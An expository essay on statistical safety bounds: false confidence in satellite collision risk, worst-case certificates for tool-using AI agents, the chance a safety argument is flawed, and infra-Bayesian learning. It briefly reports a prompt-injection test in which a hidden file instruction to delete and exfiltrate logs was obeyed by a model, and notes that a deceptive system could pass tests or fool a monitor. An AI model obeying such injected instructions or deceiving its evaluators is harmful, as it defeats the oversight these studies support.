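Frequentists also argue that Bayesian probabilities can be systematically reassuring when the data are poor. The best-known example comes from *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (2017), in which Michael Balch, Ryan Martin and Scott Ferson examined how satellite operators calculate collision risk.

Two satellites collide if their centres pass within R of each other, where R is their combined radius. Suppose tracking data give an estimated miss distance d, with a standard error of σ in each direction. If the operator treats every relative position as equally likely beforehand, and σ is large compared with R, the probability of a collision is about

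(R²/2σ²) exp(−d²/2σ²)

Suppose R is 20 metres, the estimated miss distance is 200 metres, and an alarm sounds if the probability reaches 0.0001, a threshold that operators commonly use.

| Tracking error σ | Computed probability of collision | Chance of an alarm if the satellites are heading straight for each other |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.00003 | 99.9% |
| 141 m | 0.0037 | 99% |
| 500 m | 0.0007 | 88% |
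| 1,000 m | 0.0002 | 50% |
| 2,000 m | 0.00005 | 0% |

The probability peaks near 0.0037 and then falls as the data get worse. It is low at an error of 50 metres because the data show that the satellites will probably miss, and at 2,000 metres because they could be almost anywhere. At the larger error, even an estimated miss distance of zero gives a probability of only 0.00005, so the alarm never sounds and the operator is always at least 99.995% sure of safety, even when the satellites are about to collide.

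Balch and his co-authors proved that, under a mild technical condition, this can happen to any method that expresses uncertainty about a continuous quantity as a single probability distribution. For any true value, and any confidence level and frequency below 100%, there is a false claim to which the method gives at least that much confidence at least that often. One such claim is that the value lies outside a sufficiently small interval around the true value. The method will nearly always give that interval a low probability, and therefore give the false claim a high one.

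*No-prior Bayes reIMagined* (2025) grants that the theorem is in a sense trivial, since nobody should worry about a claim that excludes only a tiny interval. The theorem matters in practice if it also affects claims that people care about. Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, found that the problem was mild when they estimated a single quantity and much worse when they combined several in a nonlinear way. In one simulation, they estimated the ratio of two averages from 100 noisy measurements of each. The true ratio was 10, but in more than 80% of the datasets the posterior gave a probability of 5% or less to the whole range from 6 to 14. Safety estimates that multiply several poorly known factors are nonlinear too, so they may have the same problem.

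*False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (Martin, 2019) attributes false confidence to the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its opposite add up to 1. When the data provide little information, the probability of a collision is low, so the rule makes the probability of safety high. Under Martin's alternative, belief in a collision and belief in safety can both be low.

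Balch and his co-authors recommend confidence regions. The operator draws a region around the estimated relative position that will contain the true one 95% of the time, and moves the satellite unless the region rules out a collision. In this example, the region is a circle with a radius of 2.45σ. If the tracking error σ is 50 metres, the radius is 122 metres, so the satellite can stay on course when the estimated miss distance is 200 metres. If the error is 2,000 metres, the radius is 4.9 kilometres, and the operator has to move the satellite at the same estimated distance. When the satellites really are on a collision course, the operator will move the satellite at least 95% of the time, however bad the tracking is.

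A single curve can also have good coverage for the claim that matters. *Confidence in confidence distributions!* (Cunen, Hjort and Schweder, 2020) builds one from how often each miss distance would produce the data. In simulations of satellites just barely on a collision course, the Bayesian method gave a miss more and more confidence as the noise grew, while the new method wrongly gave a miss more than 95% confidence in only 5% of datasets. For one noisy observation, the new method gave a collision 22% confidence, and the Bayesian method gave it just under 5%.

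### The Bayesian reply

Many Bayesians see no paradox here. Commenters on the LessWrong post *the false confidence theorem and bayesian reasoning*, which defends the theorem, argued that someone who knows almost nothing about two satellites should assign a low collision probability, because collisions are rare. One compared this to a lottery, where you can know nothing about tomorrow's numbers and still be confident that you won't win.

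The Bayesian method is also reliable, in a different sense, if its prior matches the real traffic: about one in 20,000 encounters with a computed probability of 0.00005 will then end in a collision. The table's last column covers only encounters that will end in a collision, and an operator can't know in advance which those are. She might reasonably care more about the total number of collisions across all her encounters than about the fraction of impending collisions she would miss.

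NASA's collision-risk analysts reached a similar conclusion for practical reasons. In *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, Hejduk, Snow and Newman accept that a low probability from poor data is no evidence of safety, but they would still treat it like any other low probability. About 95% of the debris large enough to destroy a satellite is too small to track, so operators already accept most of the collision risk, and manoeuvres carry risks too, such as a stuck thruster. The analysts applied a version of the confidence-region rule to past encounters of twelve NASA spacecraft. One day before closest approach, it would have required action in 335 poorly tracked cases, compared with 33 under the usual threshold.

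This reply works well for satellites because operators have records of thousands of encounters and can check the prior against them. No such record exists for catastrophes caused by advanced AI, and the prior is what people disagree about. Some Bayesians also distrust priors meant to express ignorance. Andrew Gelman, a Bayesian statistician, complained in *The general problem I have with noninformatively-derived Bayesian probabilities* (2015) that the probabilities such priors produce "tend to be too strong".

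The NASA analysts' argument does show that frequentists have to decide which mistake their procedure should keep rare. Hejduk and colleagues presume that the satellites will miss and want evidence before they act, whereas Balch and his co-authors presume a possible collision until the data rule it out. An AI regulator would have to choose between the same two defaults, and coverage doesn't determine the choice.

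### Certificates for tool-using agents

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, October 2026) applies confidence sets to AI agents that act through software tools, such as commands to read or delete a file. It also takes the worst case over everything the data leave open.

Engineers first choose a few yes-or-no questions about the agent's situation, such as whether it has permission to write files. Each combination of answers is a state. Logs of past tasks record which state followed each tool call. A filter lists the calls the agent may make in each state, and the agent can always stop and hand over to a human.

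For each combination of state and call, Baheri and Wei build a set of probability distributions over the next state. It contains every distribution whose total difference from the observed frequencies is at most

β = √[(2/n₀) ln((2ᵏ − 2)R/δ)]

Here n₀ is the number of observations, k the number of possible next states, and R the number of combinations. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the sets contain their true distributions. With 4,000 observations, two possible next states, 100 combinations and δ = 0.05, β is 0.064, so an outcome that never occurred in the logs could still have a probability of up to 3.2%. With too few observations, the set includes every possible distribution.

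A program then works backwards from the end of the task. At each step it uses the worst call the agent is permitted to make and the worst distribution in the set. The result is an upper limit on the probability that the agent does irreversible harm during the task. This limit holds for any model behind the filter, so the owner can replace the model without recalculating it.

The logs are not independent samples, because each outcome affects what the agent does next. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists bounds from such data as an open problem for AI agents. Baheri and Wei fix the number of observations per combination in advance and discard any extras, which lets them prove the bound without assuming independence.

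A test of the method used a simulated file system and logs of 4,000 tasks by an agent that never did anything dangerous. A filter that treated the observed frequencies as the true probabilities certified zero risk and blocked nothing, and an adversarial agent did harm every time. The new filter blocked 4.2% of the combinations, and the adversarial agent did no harm.

They then put small open-weight language models behind the same filter. In some tasks, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. Without the filter, the largest model obeyed in 31 of 39 such tasks. With the filter, six language-model setups and the original scripted agent ran 1,050 tasks in total with no unsafe outcome. By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence limit on their average rate of unsafe outcomes is 0.29%. Each ran only 150 tasks, so the limit for any one of them is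 2%. The largest model succeeded as often with the filter as without it.

The certificate assumes that the engineers have chosen enough facts that, given the current state and the call, the rest of the history doesn't affect what happens next. If the history can shift the probabilities by a total of η, the bound on a task of T steps rises by up to Tη/2. In the file system, where T was 10, an η of 0.01 could add up to 0.05, which was the entire risk budget. Baheri and Wei's statistical test for such dependence worked when they deliberately removed an important fact, but they stress that passing it doesn't prove the facts are sufficient. The engineers also have to list every state each call could lead to, and the guarantee fails if they leave one out.

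### Whose error rate, and under what conditions

Coverage is a property of the procedure, while a regulator usually wants to know about the system she is about to license. Suppose 1,000 systems each fail on 0.4% of runs. About 18 of them will pass all of their thousand tests and be falsely certified as having a failure rate of at most 0.3%. The coverage guarantee still holds, because only 1.8% of the systems tested received false certificates. If most of the 1,000 systems had been very safe, nearly all the certificates would have been true. To decide how far to trust a certificate, the regulator therefore needs a prior for how common bad systems are.

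Rare catastrophes are a further problem because showing that a harm has a probability below one in a million per run takes about three million runs without that harm. For a probability below one in a million per year, a developer would need three million years of operation, or that many copies running for a year, and the copies would have to fail independently. Developers can do this for small software errors, but not for a disaster that would affect all the copies at once.

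The tests also have to resemble actual use. Martin and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Karl Popper in which researchers study swans only in Raleigh, North Carolina. One hypothesis is that all swans are white, and another is that swans are white in Raleigh and black everywhere else. No number of white swans in Raleigh changes a Bayesian's relative odds on the two, as with the deceptive system that passes every test. Plausibilities don't help either, because both hypotheses predict the observations perfectly and stay fully plausible. For a deceptive system, a limit of 3/n applies only to its behaviour in tests.

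Baheri and Wei's certificate doesn't have this weakness, because its worst case covers every model the filter could contain, including a deceptive one. But it depends on the software responding to each tool call as it did in the logs. Those responses may change after deployment, and Bensalem and colleagues list such changes among the unsolved problems.

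## The sceptical case: a bound is only as good as its model

Every bound so far depends on an assumption that can't be tested by the calculation itself. The rule of three holds only if the tests resemble actual use, and the guardrail's bound holds only if the true theory is on its list. Sceptics conclude that "at most one in a billion" means "at most one in a billion if the assumptions hold", and that the chance of the assumptions failing is usually much larger than one in a billion.

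### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made this argument about the risk that a particle accelerator destroys the earth. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. A safety analysis gives P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The public wants to know P(X), which also depends on what happens if it isn't:

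P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose an analysis puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a 0.001 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is 0.001. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the risk, making the total about a thousand times the analysis's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed.

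Ord and colleagues think that a 0.001 chance of a flaw is optimistic. They cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many serious errors never lead to a retraction. The flaw can be in the calculation, the model or the underlying theory. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, although lives depend on the arithmetic. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model neglected lithium-7's contribution. Lord Kelvin calculated that the earth was 20 to 40 million years old because physicists of his day didn't know about radioactivity, which keeps the planet warm.

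Another of their examples is a 1999 analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York. The analysis put the probability of creating a particle that would convert the earth into "strange matter" below two in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, over a million times the bound.

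Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the case for its safety. The case relied on the earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are harmless, but people could only observe a planet that had survived. Their corrected bound was lower, at one in a trillion per year. The mistake turned out not to matter, but nobody could have known that before it was found.

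The hardest number to estimate is P(X | not A), and Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it should be. A natural choice is the probability the assessor would have given without the argument, but that brings back the dispute about priors. If both groups of forecasters who disagree about AI extinction accepted a proof with a 0.001 chance of being flawed, the sceptics, whose prior is 0.001, would put the risk at about one in a million. The concerned group, whose prior is 0.25, would put it at about one in 4,000. The proof would lower both estimates about a thousandfold, but they would still differ by a factor of about 250.

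### Would this forbid everything?

Critics worried that this reasoning would forbid every action, because no argument is certain to be sound. For example, nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do that, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two expected losses cancel.

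This reply works for pencils but is less useful for advanced AI, because people have proposed specific ways it could cause a catastrophe. Withholding a system could also lead to deaths, for example if it would have helped stop a pandemic. But there is no reason to expect the two risks to be equal, so somebody has to estimate both.

Another objection, that a possible flaw makes the probability more uncertain without making it higher, may be right for middling probabilities. But when the estimate is below one in a billion, the true figure could be much higher and only slightly lower.

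The chance of a flaw also needn't stay at 0.001. If a second argument has the same chance of being flawed, and its flaws are independent of the first's, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. A 2008 analysis of the Large Hadron Collider used this approach for black holes, arguing that they would evaporate, that any stable ones would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, and that if they could lose it, the survival of dense stars showed that dangerous ones don't form.

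Independent safety arguments are harder to make for AI. A developer might argue that a system is safe because it passed its tests and because a monitor found nothing suspicious in its reasoning. But a system that could deceive the testers might also deceive the monitor, so the chance that both arguments fail could be almost as high as the chance that one does.

Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take safety analyses at face value, the remaining 10% raises a risk estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

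### Adding the model's error to the bound

The same point has an exact form when the worry is about the model. Suppose the model gives harm a probability of at most b, and the true distribution differs from the model by at most η in total variation. This is the distance used earlier for two people's opinions, the largest gap between their probabilities for any event. Harm is one of those events, so

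true probability of harm ≤ b + η

If an assessor knows only b and η, she can't justify a bound lower than b + η, because the true distribution might assign η more probability to harmful outcomes than the model does. With b at one in a billion and η at 0.001, the corrected bound is about 0.001. That is a thousand times the estimate from Ord and colleagues' formula, because this correction includes no guess about how often a mistaken model leads to harm. The corrected bound is also the upper probability for the credal set of all distributions within η of the model, so it works much like ε-contamination, except that the doubt is about the model instead of the prior.

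Errors can accumulate when a system acts repeatedly, as in the footnote in Dalrymple and colleagues' paper. An η of one in a million per step adds up to about 0.001 over a thousand steps.

Testing alone can't establish that η is very small. An event that never occurred in n real runs could still have a probability of about 3/n (the rule of three), even if the model gives it zero. If those runs are a developer's only evidence for the model, it can't give her a tighter bound than that. To get one, she needs another reason to trust the model, such as well-established physics or a proof about the code.

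He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, propose a way to estimate the gap for robots and self-driving cars. They add up four quantities:

true failure rate ≤ failure rate in simulation + sampling error + system gap + environment gap

The sampling error arises because the developer can simulate only a limited number of situations. The system gap is how much the failure rate changes because the simulated robot behaves differently from the real one, and the environment gap is how much it changes because the simulated surroundings differ from the real ones. These gaps count only inaccuracies that affect the failure rate, so the bound is less conservative than one based on total variation. For example, a simulator can get the colour of every car wrong without loosening the bound if colour doesn't affect crashes.

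For aircraft, He and colleagues cite a threshold of one failure per billion flight hours. Thirty billion simulated hours without a failure would reduce the sampling error to about a tenth of that threshold. But if the simulator leaves out a hazard that occurs once in ten million real hours and always causes a failure, the environment gap is 100 times the threshold. No amount of simulation would reveal this gap.

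The inequality holds for any simulator, however bad. Its proof adds and subtracts the simulated failure rates and takes absolute values, so the inequality identifies what the developer has to measure but doesn't provide the measurements. He and colleagues suggest proving safety formally for ordinary situations and sampling only the rest. Their proof shows that this reduces the sampling error but doesn't change the other two gaps.

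For the environment gap, they suggest estimating how much more common each kind of situation is in reality than in the simulator. That requires real examples, and there are few of the rare situations that matter most. For the system gap, they suggest comparing simulations with road tests. A system that recognises tests and behaves well in them would have a large system gap, but the comparison would miss this gap if the system also recognised the road tests. The developer would also have to repeat the verification after every software update.

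He and colleagues present the method as an objective alternative to traditional risk assessment, in which experts can reach different results. That claim is fair for the sampling error, and for gaps that a developer can measure with plenty of real data. Where such data don't exist, an expert still has to judge how large the gaps are.

### When the true theory is missing

The guardrail described earlier takes the worst case over plausible theories, but its theorem assumes realizability, which means that the true theory must be among those considered and have a prior above zero. Gelb (2025) argues in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* that this is never realistic for an AI acting in the open world. The world is far too complex for any theory the AI could compute. The AI's own hardware is also part of the world, so an exact theory of the world would have to include an exact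 model of the AI. The same difficulty arises when other agents try to predict the AI.

A commenter on the essay pointed out that a learner can sometimes identify a process it couldn't compute. Suppose a black box returns either the size of the largest group of mutually connected points in a network or the size of the largest group of points with no connections between them. Both are very hard to calculate for large networks, but if you enter a network of 50 points that are all connected to each other, the answer is 50 in the first case and 1 in the second. Another commenter replied that such cases are contrived, and that no list anyone could write down and learn from would contain an exact description of the universe.

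*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a note submitted to LessWrong, argues that checking realizability amounts to solving the original problem. To know that the list contains the truth, someone would have to verify that the system's picture of the world is accurate wherever harm is possible, and that is much of what the safety bound was supposed to establish. (LessWrong automatically rejected the note under its rule against text written with language models, but the argument doesn't depend on who wrote it.)

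The argument is strongest for systems that can act almost anywhere. In a narrow setting, such as Baheri and Wei's file system, checking the model may be much easier than checking the AI.

The note also claims that if the true theory is missing, the guarantee doesn't hold even approximately. But Bengio and colleagues remark that for independent data from an unchanging source, the posterior still settles on the theories closest to the truth, as measured by relative entropy (also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence).

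Gelb gives one example in which this works tolerably and another in which beliefs never settle. An observer believes that a coin has some fixed bias and treats every bias as equally likely. If the coin actually alternates between heads and tails, her probability of heads settles at 1/2, which is right on average even though the next flip is always certain. If the coin instead lands heads once, tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times and so on, her probability swings back and forth forever. At the end of each run she gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that has just come up, but every flip in the next run lands on the other side. Bengio and colleagues' remark doesn't cover either example, because the flips depend on their position in the sequence. It also doesn't cover most AI agents, because their actions affect what they observe next.

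Even with independent data, the theory that predicts best overall can be badly wrong about harm. Suppose an AI causes harm on one run in 1,000 and, separately, users accept its answer on half of all runs. The guardrail's list contains only two theories:

| | Probability of harm | Probability that the user accepts | Relative entropy from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Theory A | 0.000001 | 0.5 | 0.006 |
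| Theory B | 0.001 | 0.4 | 0.020 |

The posterior settles on theory A. Over 10,000 runs the AI causes harm about ten times, and each harm favours B over A by a factor of 1,000. But B's predictions about users are slightly worse than A's on average, and over 10,000 runs those small losses outweigh the evidence from the harms. The guardrail drops B from its list of plausible theories and reports a harm probability of one in a million, which is a thousand times too low.

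Closeness does provide some protection. Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance by the square root of half the relative entropy. For theory A this gives an η of 0.054, so the corrected bound on harm is about 5%. That bound is correct, but it is over 50 times the true rate, and nobody could calculate it without already knowing the truth. A corrected bound near one in a million would require a relative entropy of about two in a trillion.

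The problem is worse if nobody records the harm, because two theories can then predict the observations equally well and still disagree completely about harm. The later proposal to train a disinterested predictor doesn't address this kind of mistake either, because its guarantee is relative to the posterior. In that proposal, Bengio and colleagues call harm from honest mistakes due to a lack of data "out of scope".

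### Hypotheses that leave things open

Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to derive bounds from theories that describe only part of the world, which might remove the need for a complete true theory. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have been developing since 2020, is an attempt to build a whole theory of learning on such partial descriptions. Each hypothesis is a credal set, a set of probability distributions that fixes some features of the world and leaves the rest open. The true distribution only has to lie in one of these sets, so the learner never needs an exact description of it.

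For example, Gelb imagines a questioner with two yes-or-no questions. The answers are independent, and each has a 50% chance of being "yes". The questioner picks one question to ask, and you may bet on the answer or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

Bob, an ordinary Bayesian, assumes that his choice of bet doesn't affect whether he is right. He expects to gain 5 cents per bet, so he accepts. But the questioner is very good at predicting both the answers and Bob's bets, and asks a question Bob will get wrong unless he would get both questions right. That happens only a quarter of the time, so Bob loses 47.5 cents per bet on average.

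Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a hypothesis that fixes the 50% chances but leaves open how the questioner chooses. She judges each option by its worst case across all the ways the questioner might choose. Betting could cost her 47.5 cents on average and declining costs nothing, so she declines. She doesn't need a theory of the questioner, who may be far more complicated than she is.

A safety engineer could use a hypothesis of the same form: "With the breaker on, the grid fails on at most one day in 1,000, whatever the weather, the customers and any hackers do." The hypothesis could be true even if no one could model the hackers.

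### What an infra-Bayesian learner tries to achieve

A learner usually starts with many hypotheses and doesn't know which one is true. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe the task as a game. An adversary secretly picks a hypothesis from the learner's list. In each round the learner chooses an action, the adversary picks any distribution that the hypothesis allows for that action, and the learner observes an outcome drawn from it. Let V be the highest average reward per round that someone who knew the hypothesis could guarantee:

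V = the maximum over actions of the minimum expected reward that the hypothesis allows

regret after T rounds = T × V − the learner's total expected reward

The goal is for regret to grow more slowly than T, whichever hypothesis is true and whatever the adversary does. The learner's average reward then can't stay below V by any fixed amount. The learner only has to match the best guarantee, not the best action in hindsight.

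*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a two-armed slot machine. The first arm pays $1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change before every pull, perhaps in response to the player. The second arm guarantees an average of at least 40 cents a pull and the first only 30, so V is 0.4 and an infra-Bayesian always pulls the second.

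She keeps choosing the second arm even if the first has paid more for years, because an adversary might be waiting for her to switch. She could earn up to 30 cents less per pull than the best arm in hindsight, while a player who always chose the first arm could earn up to 50 cents less. A Bayesian has to choose a prior before deciding, and some priors favour the first arm. But Aryal and colleagues point out that a Bayesian who treated all the allowed combinations as equally likely would also choose the second arm.

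### The trap experiment

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian agent of this kind and compared it with Bayesian agents on a machine with a trap. One arm pays 1 unit with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "safe" world that is the whole game. In a "risky" world, the better-paying arm occasionally costs 1,000 units. (The reported figures imply a 1% chance per pull and 100 pulls per run.)

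The Bayesian agents had a prior for how likely the world was to be risky. The infra-Bayesian agent had no prior and planned for the worse of the two possible worlds, risky or safe. Regret here is an agent's loss compared with an agent that knows which world it is in.

| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
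| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In the mostly risky worlds, the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior typically kept pulling the trapped arm until it had lost 1,000 units. Letting it explore more with Thompson sampling hardly helped. The infra-Bayesian agent did exactly as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior. Its median regret of 9.6 corresponds to one pull of the trapped arm, because even a cautious agent had to find out which arm was trapped.

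In the mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent had a regret of 39.6, which means it chose the worse arm 99 times out of 100. It avoided the Bayesian agent's 1.5% catastrophe rate but gave up more than half of the available reward.

These results support planning for the worst when the prior might be badly wrong. They are much weaker evidence about cases where none of the agent's hypotheses is true, which infra-Bayesianism is mainly meant to handle. The Bayesian agents' hypotheses included both the safe and the risky world, and even the misinformed agent gave the risky world a prior of 1%. A more relevant test would put the agents in a world that no Bayesian hypothesis describes but that lies inside one of the infra-Bayesian sets. Aryal and colleagues also tested only small problems in which one pull doesn't change the situation for the next, and they acknowledge that their agents' regret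 still grows in proportion to time.

### Which hypotheses a computer can handle

Earlier work by Kosoy showed that low regret is possible for a large class of these games, but not that a computer could achieve it in a reasonable time. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak found a class of games for which a computer can. In these games, actions are points in one ball and outcomes are points in another. Both balls may have many dimensions, and the reward is linear in both the action and the outcome. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that limit the average outcome of each action. The adversary controls everything the equations leave open.

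Their algorithm keeps a region of outcomes it has learned to expect and picks the action whose worst outcome in that region is best. It penalises outcomes outside the region instead of strictly excluding them. It repeats the action until the average result is clearly outside the region, then enlarges the region and chooses again. The number of enlargements grows only with the logarithm of T. The algorithm doesn't need to learn about outcomes the adversary doesn't use, because those outcomes can't reduce its reward.

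Regret grows roughly as √T, which is the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved the rate from T^(2/3). The running time grows polynomially with T and the size of the problem.

The problem becomes NP-hard with small changes, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle) or letting the actions form a general shape with flat sides. NP-hard means that a fast algorithm for this problem would also solve a huge range of problems for which nobody has found one. In both cases, finding the best action is hard even for a learner who knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding the best action is easy for such a learner, but learning is still hard. They conclude that their class lies at the boundary of what is tractable. A useful description of a power grid or an economy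 may well fall outside that class.

### What the learner still has to assume

Low regret is also weaker than a safety bound. Suppose each harmful outcome counts as a loss of 1, and a learner who knew the true hypothesis could keep the harm rate at one in a million. If a learner who doesn't know it has regret of about √T after T rounds, its average harm rate after a million rounds could still be higher by about one in 1,000. Reducing that excess to one in a million would take around a trillion rounds. The guarantee also allows most of the harm to happen early, while the learner is still finding out which hypothesis is true. That may be acceptable for dropped parcels, but a learner can't recover from a catastrophe that prevents any further rounds.

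The learner needs no prior over its hypotheses, but the truth must lie inside at least one of them, which is a weaker form of realizability. A developer can ensure this by including the hypothesis that anything can happen, but if that is the only true hypothesis, the guarantee is vacuous. Each feature a hypothesis fixes makes its guarantee stronger but gives the hypothesis another way to be false. The bound used by the engineer with the breaker still depends on the assumption that the grid fails on at most one day in 1,000, whatever the hackers do. If she thinks there is a 0.001 chance that this assumption is false, she has to add that probability to her bound.

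## Whether deciding by the worst case is coherent

Many of the bounds described so far are worst cases over a set of priors, theories or distributions. Critics say that people who decide by the worst case turn down guaranteed gains, pay to avoid information and abandon their own plans. If the critics are right, a regulator who licenses systems by their upper probability of harm is deciding incoherently, which is worse than being too careful.

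### Three rules for a set of probabilities

An option's expected value is its average payoff, weighted by probability. With a credal set, each option has a whole range of expected values, and there are three main rules for choosing between the ranges:

- *Γ-maximin* chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest.
- *Maximality* rejects an option if some rival has a higher expected value under every probability in the set.
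- *E-admissibility* keeps an option only if it has the highest expected value under at least one probability in the set.

All three agree with ordinary expected value when the set has only one member, as Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues note. With more members they can disagree. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares them on a coin that lands heads with a probability between 0.28 and 0.7. Suppose you must take one of five of his bets, with payoffs in dollars:

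| Bet | Heads | Tails | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value | Kept by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 | Maximality, E-admissibility |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 | Maximality, E-admissibility |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 | Maximality, E-admissibility |
| 4 | 0.50 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 | None |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Γ-maximin, maximality |

Γ-maximin selects bet 5, which nobody with a single probability would choose. Bet 3 is better if the probability of heads is above 0.35, and bet 2 is better if it is below 0.41. Troffaes adds that you could beat bet 5 by randomising. If you take bet 2 with probability 1/5 and bet 3 with probability 4/5, your average payoff is $2.40 on heads and $2.40 on tails. (Γ-maximin would choose this mixture if it were on offer.)

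The rules also differ on licensing. Suppose again that a system would bring $1 billion in benefits and that the harm would cost $1 trillion, and let the probability of harm lie between 0.0005 and 0.1. The expected value of licensing is then between −$99 billion and +$0.5 billion, and the value of refusing is zero. Γ-maximin requires refusal. The other two rules allow either decision, because licensing is better if the probability is 0.0005 and refusing is better if it is 0.1. So a regulator who wants the upper probability to determine the decision needs Γ-maximin, or at least a rule that requires refusal whenever the better decision depends on which probability in the range is used.

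### The axioms behind the worst case

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler 1986, journal version 1989) gave Γ-maximin its best-known justification. It starts from a puzzle Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another contains 100 balls, each red or black, in unknown proportions. You win $100 if you correctly name the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. Many people don't care which colour they bet on, but prefer to bet on the first urn.

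No single probability fits these choices. If black has a probability below 1/2 in the second urn, red has a probability above 1/2, and a bet on red there should be better than any bet on the first urn. But the choices make sense for someone who has a set of priors for the second urn and judges each bet by its lowest expected value across those priors.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem rests on six axioms about a person's preferences:

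1. She can rank any two options, and her rankings are transitive.
2. Her preference between two options stays the same if she mixes both, in the same proportion, with the same sure payoff (certainty-independence).
3. If she ranks three options in order, some mixture of the best and the worst is better than the middle one, and some other mixture is worse (continuity).
4. If one option is at least as good as another however things turn out, she likes it at least as much (monotonicity).
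5. If she is indifferent between two options, she likes a mixture of them at least as much as either (uncertainty aversion).
6. She is not indifferent between everything.

They prove that the first five hold exactly when she has a utility function u and a closed, convex set C of probability distributions, and ranks each option f by

value of f = the minimum, over all P in C, of the expected value of u(f) under P

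The sixth axiom makes the set C unique.

Axiom 2 replaces a stronger axiom in the standard theory, under which she could mix both options with any third option, risky or not, without changing her preference. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that the stronger axiom doesn't allow for hedging. Suppose you are indifferent between betting on red and betting on black in the second urn. If you let a fair coin choose the colour, your chance of winning is 1/2 whatever the urn contains, and you might reasonably prefer that to either bet. The stronger axiom rules out this preference, but Axiom 2 allows it because it only covers mixing with a sure payoff, which can't hedge against anything.

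Kosoy and Pathak cite this theorem in support of the rule their learner follows. It shows that someone who decides by the worst case can have orderly preferences. But axiom 5 assumes the dislike of ambiguity that a critic would question, and C is whatever set fits the person's choices, which need not be the set her evidence supports. Axiom 1 is also a problem because it includes completeness, which people gave up when they argued for leaving a probability open. An assessor who says she can't compare two options and then ranks them by Γ-maximin needs a further reason for that ranking. One possible reason is that she has to act and would rather err on the side of safety.

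The axioms also concern choices at a single moment, while most of the objections concern a series of choices.

### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, asks what someone with a range of probabilities should do about two bets. Suppose her probability of rain tomorrow ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. She knows in advance that she will be offered bet A and then, a moment later, bet B. She learns nothing about the weather in between and cares only about money.

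| | Rain | No rain | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 | −$5 | $12.50 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | $10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 | $5 | $5 |

If she judges each bet separately by its lowest expected value, she refuses both and misses the certain $5 she would get by taking both. The two lowest values add up to −$12.50, but they come from different probabilities. Bet A is at its worst if the probability of rain is 0.8, and bet B if it is 0.1. Someone with a single probability would accept A if it was below 0.6 and B if it was above 0.4, so they would always accept at least one. Elga thinks any perfectly rational person would accept at least one, and concludes that rationality requires a single probability.

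He considers several ways to keep the range. She could bet according to its midpoint, 0.45. But a ticket that pays $100 if it rains would then be worth exactly $45 to her, and evidence too thin to fix a probability should also be too thin to fix a price. Alternatively, refusing A could narrow her range to 0.6–0.8, so that she then accepts B. But by the same logic, putting on a rain poncho would make her confident of rain, and putting on a suede jacket would make her confident of sunshine. A third proposal is that refusing A commits her to accepting B. Elga answers that if she has refused A, taking B has the same consequences as if nobody had ever offered her A, so the refusal gives her no new reason to take it.

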